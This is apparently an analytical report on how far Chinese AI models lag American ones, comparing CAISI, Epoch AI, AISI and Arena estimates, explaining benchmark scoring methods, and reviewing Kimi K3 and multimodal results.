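| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined | IRT score | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested. It scored 800 points, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

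The 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 translate into odds like this:

10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14

A 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, or between roughly 11 and 18 times given the margins of error on the two scores. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are one to one and GPT-5.5's are 14 to one, which is a success rate of about 93%. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99% of the time, so the same 460 points produce a much smaller difference in success rate.

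The factor of 14 is larger than the ratio between the models' odds on most of the benchmarks in the table, largely because the formula describes single tasks, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5's odds were 2.4 and V4 Pro's were 0.47, a factor of five. The factor was smaller still on the other tests, apart from OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. For example, V4 Pro would score 50% on a test where it solves a third of the tasks 99% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 1% of the time. With odds 14 times better on every task, GPT-5.5 would succeed on about 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the three groups and score 69%. Including tasks that are too easy or too hard for both models makes the difference between them look much smaller.

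The gap also varies widely between subjects, which a single number doesn't show. V4 Pro was never more than three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 in the mathematics contests, but it was 33 to 39 points behind in cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and PortBench. The overall gap depends on how these results are weighted. CAISI counts its five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, counts as much as the three mathematics contests together. By the time CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it had dropped abstract reasoning and added a second cybersecurity test, so its May and July scores don't measure exactly the same mix of skills.

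DeepSeek's own technical report gives a much smaller lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so it can't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly, but the list could still favor one side. CAISI is a US government body with a stake in the answer, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says it probably has a political agenda.

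The most suspicious results in the table are in software. V4 Pro came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified but fell 34 points behind on the private PortBench. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and the model scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored only 42% on PortBench, far below the older Opus 4.6's 60%. Training on the public problems, or heavily on similar ones, would produce this pattern.

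But besides being private, PortBench uses a different kind of task from SWE-bench Verified, probably one that is harder for these models. The widest gap in the table, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Chinese developers may be further behind on long, difficult tasks, and public benchmarks contain too few of these. A private version of SWE-bench Verified, with new problems of the same kind and difficulty, would distinguish between the two explanations.

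CAISI also measured the gap in cost. It looked for an American model of similar ability and price and found only GPT-5.4 mini, at 749 points. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost across the seven ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input tokens but only a fifth as much for input that the model has already processed. Agents reread their own history at every step, so the price of previously processed input can matter more.

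### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses the same idea with one more quantity. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks as examples, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, with the same difficulty of 145.4 and different slopes:

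| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point gain in capability raises a model's ARC-AGI score by 47 percentage points and its WeirdML score by 20. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models with capability near 145, while WeirdML still gives some information about much weaker and much stronger models. CAISI's version has no slope, so it treats every task as equally good at telling models apart.

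Epoch AI uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, not its results on individual tasks. It estimates the models' capabilities together with each benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise, without using release dates, countries or training compute. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends carry little information. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The points have no other meaning and can't be compared with CAISI's.

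The index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI owns and runs the index, but Google's models are among those it ranks. The code is public and nobody sets the weights by hand, so the choice of benchmarks is the main way the index could favour one company.

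If most of the index's 41 tests measure the same few skills, "general capability" will mostly mean those skills. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. The 90% interval for Qwen3-235B-Thinking runs from 141.9 to 148.4, and the one for OpenAI's o3 from 144.5 to 148.8. The index puts o3 ahead, but the intervals overlap, so either model could be the more capable one.

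### From points to months

To turn a gap in points into a lag, one has to know how fast the frontier moves:

lag = gap in points / points the frontier gains per month

On CAISI's scale, American models rose from about 800 points to 1,260 in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 57 points a month. At 40 points a month, the same 460-point gap would have been a lag of eleven and a half months. The lag in months can therefore shrink when American models improve faster, even if Chinese models don't close the gap in points.

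On Epoch AI's index too, the number of months a point gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. GPT-5 came out 13.6 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 20 points higher, a gain of about 1.5 points a month. Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged by four months, which corresponds to 8 points and implies a gain of about 2 points a month. At the earlier rate, an 8-point gap would be a lag of more than five months.

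The speed in turn depends on which models go into the trend line. CAISI draws a straight line for each country through its frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. It starts with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model trained to reason at length before answering. Starting earlier would change the slope, because progress before o1 came at a different rate. Each line also rests on few points, since most of the 35 models whose results CAISI used never set a national record. CAISI therefore draws a shaded band around each line to show which other lines would fit the data about as well.

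To estimate China's lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far on each day since 2023 and counts back to the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. It averages these daily lags, rather than fitting trend lines, to get its seven-month figure for 2023 to 2025. The lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops suddenly. When Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025, a little over three months had passed since o3 overtook its score. By 1 December no Chinese model had done noticeably better, and the lag had risen to seven and a half months.

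Kimi K3 shows how much the method matters for a single model. The day after its release in July 2026, scaling01 calculated its lag in several ways:

| Index | Counting from the nearest American models | Comparing smooth trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The trend lines probably give longer lags because K3 was a jump, so a line through all the leading Chinese models puts China's level that July below K3's actual score. scaling01 admits that this could underrate K3 but prefers the lines, because they don't swing with every release and nothing about K3's size suggested a lasting break in the trend. The line is the better measure of the usual distance between the two countries, though counting from the nearest models better shows how good K3 is.

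The choice of index matters more here than the choice of line. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 predicted one of 158.3 from the Artificial Analysis result. When the first of Epoch AI's own test results arrived, the estimate fell to 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At 1.5 to 2 points a month, that interval is two to three months wide. Whether the gap appears to be widening can also depend on the index. The Decoder set a CAISI chart that showed the gap widening beside an Artificial Analysis chart that showed it staying about the same.

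All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Planners may care more about the forward-looking lag, the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both countries advance at the same steady speed. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its April 2026 launch, although the backward-looking lag was about six months. The estimate ranges from late December 2026 to June 2027 and assumes that the Chinese trend continues unchanged.

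Mythos Preview also shows why the starting date matters. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February 2026, and selected organisations from 7 April. On 9 June the general public got Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's scale. Measuring from February instead of June makes the lag three and a half months longer for practically the same level of ability.

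## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do estimates disagree?

CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, but other estimates for the same model differ widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart by yaroslavvb, matches each open-weight model with the earliest closed model with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, and gives V4 Pro a lag of 2.2 months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven on a long simulated attack.

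Most estimates that measure the gap in months and use many tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. Claims that the gap has closed or shrunk to a few weeks are based mainly on user votes, tests that are fairly easy for all the leading models, and a single index of everyday tasks.

### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months covers 2023 to December 2025, but its later table of scores, which runs to May 2026, allows a rough update. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the best Chinese models that spring, scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind.

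AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst with little security training to ones that need someone with ten years' experience. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

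Two of the most quoted figures are percentages. Stanford's annual *AI Index* called the gap "effectively closed" in 2026, with the best American model 2.7% ahead on Arena's ratings in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison on LiveBench put the gap at 6% in June, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

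Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, applies the method of the general index to hacking tests alone, where the top open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

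| Estimate | Period | Measure | Models compared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (range 4 to 14) | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI's index | All Chinese and American models | Epoch AI |
| 4 months | From January 2026 | Epoch AI's index | Open-weight and closed, any country | Epoch AI |
| 2.7% | March 2026 | Arena ratings | Best American and best Chinese | Stanford, in China Daily |
| 8 months | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | CAISI |
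| 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | Hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models | AISI |
| 4.4 months | September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open-weight and closed | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| 3% | September 2026 | LiveBench | V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily |
| 6 to 7 months | Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Barry |
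| 18 points (65 against 47) | November 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tom's Hardware |

Some other published figures add little to this table because they reuse its data. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts China six to seven months behind, starting from Epoch AI's average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the same month, gives six and a half months "across dozens of AI tests", which appears to be the same index.

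### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and commentators soon put it anywhere from two weeks to six months behind the US frontier. On Moonshot's own list of benchmarks, K3 mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and mostly lost to Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own tests and found that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than K3, which was within three points of Fable 5. K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

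Claims that Chinese models are weeks behind come from this ranking. K3 scored above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so it was five to seven weeks behind by this measure. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* shortened that to a "couple of weeks". It quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

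Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena, where K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 for text answers. K3 did even better on Arena's board for front-end code, with a rating of 1,679 against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No Chinese model had led that board before, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By Arena's formula, a 48-point lead means K3 would win about 57% of votes against Fable 5. That shows a real preference, but not a large difference in skill.

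The same article reports a very different result in mathematics. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

The British and American government testers then measured hacking ability, mainly with ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches. The stages are, in order, getting to the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, taking control of what the program does next, and running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. K3 didn't reach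 the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it on 20.

The simulated attack on a company's network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models 28.5, while GLM-5.2 got only to step 11. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times.

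If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two or three using the best American models. The estimate of 22 is very rough, because one success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-run company.

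K3's score on Epoch AI's index, unofficially calculated by scaling01 as 155.5, falls between these results. Its predecessors scored 148.2 in January and 151.6 in April, so Moonshot's scores have climbed fairly steadily, by 3.4 points and then 3.9, each in a little under three months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought it was closer in post-training than in pre-training.

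Four to six months is the best overall estimate of K3's lag because it covers the widest range of skills. But K3's performance varied by skill. It led in web page design, came close to the frontier on everyday agent work, and was far behind on the hardest mathematics and on hacking.

### Why the estimates disagree

**Developers choose which tests to report**, and this makes Chinese models look closer to the US frontier. Moonshot's list for K3 left out hacking and advanced mathematics, the two areas where outside testers found the model furthest behind. American developers choose their tests too, so the bias matters most when a headline relies only on tests chosen by the newer model's developer.

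**Models may have trained on the test tasks, or on very similar ones.** This also makes the gap look smaller if Chinese developers do it more. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to its benchmarks at the cost of other skills. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that GLM-5.2 did worse on benchmarks that are harder to train for. It ranked sixteenth on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, though several higher places went to versions of the same few models.

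Training on test tasks can't explain everything, because GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short hacking tasks that AISI wrote itself, while K3 was far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. These results support the other possible explanation for V4 Pro's uneven scores, that Chinese models fall behind most on long, difficult tasks. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools.

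**Testers allow different amounts of computation.** According to Mowshowitz, Moonshot's scores for K3 are all at maximum effort, which typically means many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use on similar tests. A limit on tokens would make K3 look worse, while a limit on spending could make Chinese models look better. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus attempt cost as much as 71 V4 Pro attempts. More attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then got stuck.

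Testers also differ in how hard they try to get the best out of a model. AISI made no special effort to tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which makes the gap look larger. The K3 testers switched off the safeguards around the American models. That is the right way to compare ability, but it overstates the gap in what ordinary customers can get the models to do, because K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

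**Percentages make the gap look small.** Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage of a rating means very little. If the top rating is 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means winning 56% of votes. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points higher, the same lead would be 1.6%. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages have a real zero, but they come from LiveBench, which has become fairly easy for the leading models. The November scores on Artificial Analysis's index differ by 28%, but that index has harder tests, so the larger figure doesn't mean the gap has grown ninefold since September.

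Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, but a month represents more progress when the frontier moves fast. Mowshowitz says the lag is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so K3's low score on ExploitBench is compatible with a fairly short lag.

**Open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups.** Comparing only open-weight models with closed ones leaves out closed Chinese models, which could make China look further behind. This has made little difference so far. In April 2026 the closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, below the open K2.6. The period covered matters more, because Epoch AI's seven-month average includes the early years and its four-month figure doesn't.

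**Estimates of the lag depend on when it is measured.** Newspapers compare the two countries when a new Chinese model comes out, which is when the lag is shortest. K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

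**Many of the people giving estimates have an interest in the answer.** Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants permission to sell more chips to China, which he has said is "nanoseconds behind". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and argued that "every month counts". Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put it at two to three months in a Chinese state newspaper. On the other side, CAISI is part of the US government, and 80,000 Hours uses CAISI's figure to argue that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down.

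These interests push estimates both up and down, and they matter less when the method is public. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. The report's estimate of a 4.4-month lag is still close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, which comes from different data.

**The best American models are often not public.** Estimates that date models by their public release make the American lead look shorter than it is. The correction depends on how long each side waits:

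lag in the laboratory = lag between public releases + American waiting time − Chinese waiting time

ChinaTalk's article says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, and therefore raises the lag from seven months to nine. The extra two months are the author's personal estimate. Anthropic's long internal use of Mythos Preview makes them plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows the typical wait. Chinese developers sometimes delay releases too. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

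### The position in late 2026

The gap on Artificial Analysis's index grew from three points in July to 18 in late November, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Both numbers make China's position look worse than it is.

Artificial Analysis changed its index between August and November. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August and 20 in November, although the model was the same. The revision probably lowered weaker models' scores most, and if so, much of the gap's growth from three points to 18 comes from the new tests.

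The nine-month figure is a projection. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and reasons that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in "intelligence", but Barry's figure covers only hacking.

There is better evidence that the gap has widened somewhat. In July only two American models scored above K3. By late November Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models above K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place. New tests can change models' rankings as well as the scale of their scores, but K3 had already fallen to ninth by September. Only Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure points the other way, and it rests on one benchmark where the top models were close together.

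At the start of December 2026, the best public Chinese models were probably about six or seven months behind the best public American ones, a month or two more than when K3 came out. The gap is plausibly eight or nine months if it includes models that American companies keep internal. Running older American models on Artificial Analysis's new index would allow a direct check. The time between the release of the earliest one to score at least 47 and the release of K3.1 Pro would give the lag on the same tests for both countries.

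## How do Chinese models compare on images, documents, sound and video?

Most estimates of China's lag come from text-only tests, so they are of little use for comparing models on images, sound or video. *别再问追没追上* (2026), a June article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argued that the gap depends on the task. It put Chinese models close to American ones at reading Chinese documents and generating short videos, but clearly behind at multi-step work on a computer screen. Its evidence on documents was thin. For example, it cited a Reddit user's test of 1,000 documents in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL was about 75% accurate, close to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but both models were old by the time the article appeared.

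Newer results support the claim about video, but they support the claim about documents only for transcription. The gap in screen work seems to have narrowed since spring.

### What the lag estimates leave out

None of the nine benchmarks that CAISI lists in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro uses photographs, sound or video. The trend line behind the eight-month lag draws on 16 benchmarks, including some that aren't on that list.

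Epoch AI's index contains slightly more image input. About four of its 59 current benchmarks depend on images. In GeoBench, the model must identify where a photograph was taken. In VPCT, it must predict where a ball in a drawing will land, and in OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 it must operate a computer from screenshots. A few others, such as Humanity's Last Exam, include some questions with pictures. None of the 59 tests video or sound. A model needs only four scores for a rating, so a text-only model can rank high without taking any image test. Epoch AI also leaves out ratings based on votes, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

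### What the multimodal tests ask

MMMU is a set of graduate-level questions about pictures. In one example from Vals AI, a benchmarking company, the model must explain a trend shown in an image by choosing among migration into Central Asia, disease spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, and famine after failed harvests. A model that knows some history might guess the answer without the picture.

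MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU from 2024, leaves out questions that at least three of four text models usually got right in ten attempts without the images. It also raises the number of options from four to as many as ten, which cuts the success rate of a blind guess from 25% to as low as 10%. But the text models of 2026 are much stronger and can probably answer some of the remaining 1,730 questions without the images. Testing each model with and without the images would show how much of its score depends on them.

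CMMMU is a Chinese counterpart to MMMU, with questions from Chinese university exams and textbooks. A question might show a circuit diagram or an ink painting and ask about it in Chinese. Other Chinese tests are translations, such as the Chinese version of MMBench, a more general picture test. Any writing inside the pictures stays in English, so these tests don't show much about whether a model can read a Chinese contract or shop sign. CMMMU avoids this problem, but Chinese developers are more likely to have its source material in their training data, which could exaggerate a Chinese lead.

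Moonshot didn't report a Chinese-language image test for Kimi K3. Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max beat the human entrants in a 2025 contest on understanding customer-service conversations, but doesn't give a score for any American model.

OmniDocBench, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests how well models read documents. A model gets an image of a page in Chinese or English, such as a newspaper page or an exam paper, and must write out its text, tables and formulas in the right order. Software then compares the result with a correct transcription.

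Video-MME consists of multiple-choice questions about videos of up to an hour. One question, about a film on Christmas trees, is whether a tree has more apples, candles or berries. Moonshot and Alibaba both report scores on the version with subtitles, which doesn't test hearing and lets a model answer some of the questions from the subtitles alone.

### The scores

The Qwen3.8-Max scores here come from tests Alibaba ran for the model's August 2026 launch, as reported in Labellerr's *Qwen3.8 Max vs GPT-5.6 Sol & Kimi K3*. All the other scores, including those of the American models, come from the table Moonshot published in *Kimi K3* in July 2026.

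| Test | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (picture questions) | 81.6 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
| OmniDocBench (transcribing pages) | 91.1 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 85.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro (answering from scanned documents) | 63.3 | – | 69.9 | 63.2 |
| Video-MME, with subtitles | 90.0 | 90.4 | – | 89.5 |
| MMVU (expert questions about video) | 82.1 | – | – | 81.2 |
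| OSWorld-Verified (short screen tasks) | 84.8 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (long screen tasks) | 58.3 | – | 66.1 | 62.6 |

On MMMU-Pro, the four models are within 1.8 points of each other, or about 31 questions, which is too close to rank them. The gap is clearer when the models can use Python, for instance to crop or measure a picture. Fable 5 then scores 86.5 on MMMU-Pro to K3's 83.4, and it also leads K3 on the four other vision tests that allow Python.

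The Chinese models K3 and Qwen3.8-Max beat both American models at transcribing pages, but K3 had no such lead at answering questions about documents. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about a whole collection of scanned documents, K3 was 6.6 points behind Fable 5 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Moonshot's table leaves out Google's models, which led Arena's vision rankings in March, so these comparisons are seriously incomplete. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers tune open-weight models more aggressively to benchmarks than closed ones. If so, the scores understate the gap with US models.

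One outside test looks worse for K3. In *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Kimi K3*, Roboflow, a company that sells image-recognition software, compared the models on its own five vision tasks, and Sol won all five. The widest gap was in counting objects, where Sol scored 74.3% and K3 46.0%. Sol itself ranked only eighteenth of the 63 models Roboflow had tested.

There is very little to compare on sound. K3 does not accept audio, and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's gains in recognising speakers were relative to Alibaba's own previous model. Testing Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and a current Gemini model on the same Chinese and English recordings would be a first step towards a comparison.

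### Long jobs on a screen

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to fill out a student visa application, and another is to select a suite on a hotel's booking page and stop before entering personal details. According to Steel.dev, which sells browser tools for AI agents, a task takes about 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. A model's partial score is the share of checkpoints it reaches, and it completes a task only by reaching all of them.

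The best evidence that the gap is larger on long tasks comes from four models tested on both short and long ones. The benchmark's team verified the short-task scores, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces, and ran the long tasks itself.

| Model | Short tasks completed | Long tasks, partial score | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (American) | 72.1% | 41.5% | 9 of 108 |
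| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 22.3% | 5 of 108 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% | 3 of 108 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% | 5 of 108 |

The three Chinese models, from April to June 2026, beat Sonnet 4.6 on short tasks but got about half its partial score on long ones. Sonnet 4.6 was older and wasn't Anthropic's strongest model. Part of the gap on long tasks may come from how much computation the models used, since that run cost about $2,410 for Sonnet and between $259 and $708 for the Chinese models.

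*OSWorld2.0*, which introduced the test, reports in its abstract that agents can mostly control the screen but lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives partway through, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checking their work. These failures help explain why short tasks are a poor guide.

K3 did far better in July. It scored 58.3%, above the 54.8% that the benchmark's team had measured for Claude Opus 4.8 but below Fable 5's score, so it lagged by no more weeks than it did on everyday work. K3 still trailed Fable 5 by 7.8 points on the long test, but by only 0.2 on the short one.

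Moonshot reported K3's score itself, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the run. Self-reported scores are not necessarily inflated. Snorkel AI, which helped create OSWorld 2.0, measured 62.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the 62.6% OpenAI had reported, and 68.3% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the 70.6% Anthropic had reported.

American models have since moved ahead again. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% in early September, with K3 still at 58.3%. The gaps are somewhat misleading because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its run, and OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.1 points higher on that offline subset than in OpenAI's earlier result, so about three points of Astra's lead over K3 may come from the choice of tasks.

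### Which answers people prefer

On 13 March 2026, Google held four of the top five places on Arena's vision leaderboard, where users ask about pictures (Arena, 2026). Google's best model was rated 1,288, while the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, was sixth with 1,254. By Arena's formula, that 34-point gap means Google's model would win about 55% of votes between the two.

When Qwen3.8-Max joined Arena's vision leaderboard in August, it took second place with a rating of 1,301, behind only a version of Claude Fable 5. Alibaba's best model had been fourteenth in March. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records no new Gemini model joining the leaderboard between May and late October, so Qwen3.8-Max was ranked against Google's older models.

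Its second place probably didn't last. By 9 October Arena had added Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other new American models. It had also added five Chinese models, but four of them were small or low-cost versions, so the August ranking is a poor guide to the order in December.

Chinese models lead on OmniDocBench but not in Arena's votes on reading text. On 10 April, American models held the top five places in Arena's text-reading category, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with a score of 1,322, according to a copy of the rankings published by AITNT (2026). Anthropic also led the separate document leaderboard in March, according to Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026). These votes predate K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and many of the documents were probably in English.

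Few voters will read a forty-page contract to check an answer about it, so many will judge the answer's layout and tone instead. Arena corrects for some measurable biases, such as a tendency to favour the answer on the left. In September 2025 it also removed votes from users who had asked vision models to make images, which those models couldn't do, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). A preference for well-presented wrong answers is harder to correct for, because Arena has no correct answers to compare them with.

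### Generating images and video

American companies lead in image generation. In February 2026, OpenAI was first in Arena's text-to-image ranking, followed by Google, and no Chinese model was in the top six, according to the copy in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). In April, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 1,512, which was 242 points above the next model, according to AgentWiki. With that lead, it would win about 80% of votes against that model and at least as many against any Chinese one. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro joined the ranking in the summer and may have narrowed the gap, but OpenAI added GPT-Image-2.5 in September.

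Chinese models lead in video. Google led Arena's text-to-video board in March, before ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 joined in April. By August the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* reported that Seedance had pushed aside all rivals. Several Chinese companies now compete in video. Arena added Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax's H3 to its video boards in August, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 followed.

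The lead is partly due to weaker competition. OpenAI shelved its video generator, Sora, because it cost too much to run, according to the same article. Google is still competing, and its Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash appeared on Arena ten days after Seedance 2.5.

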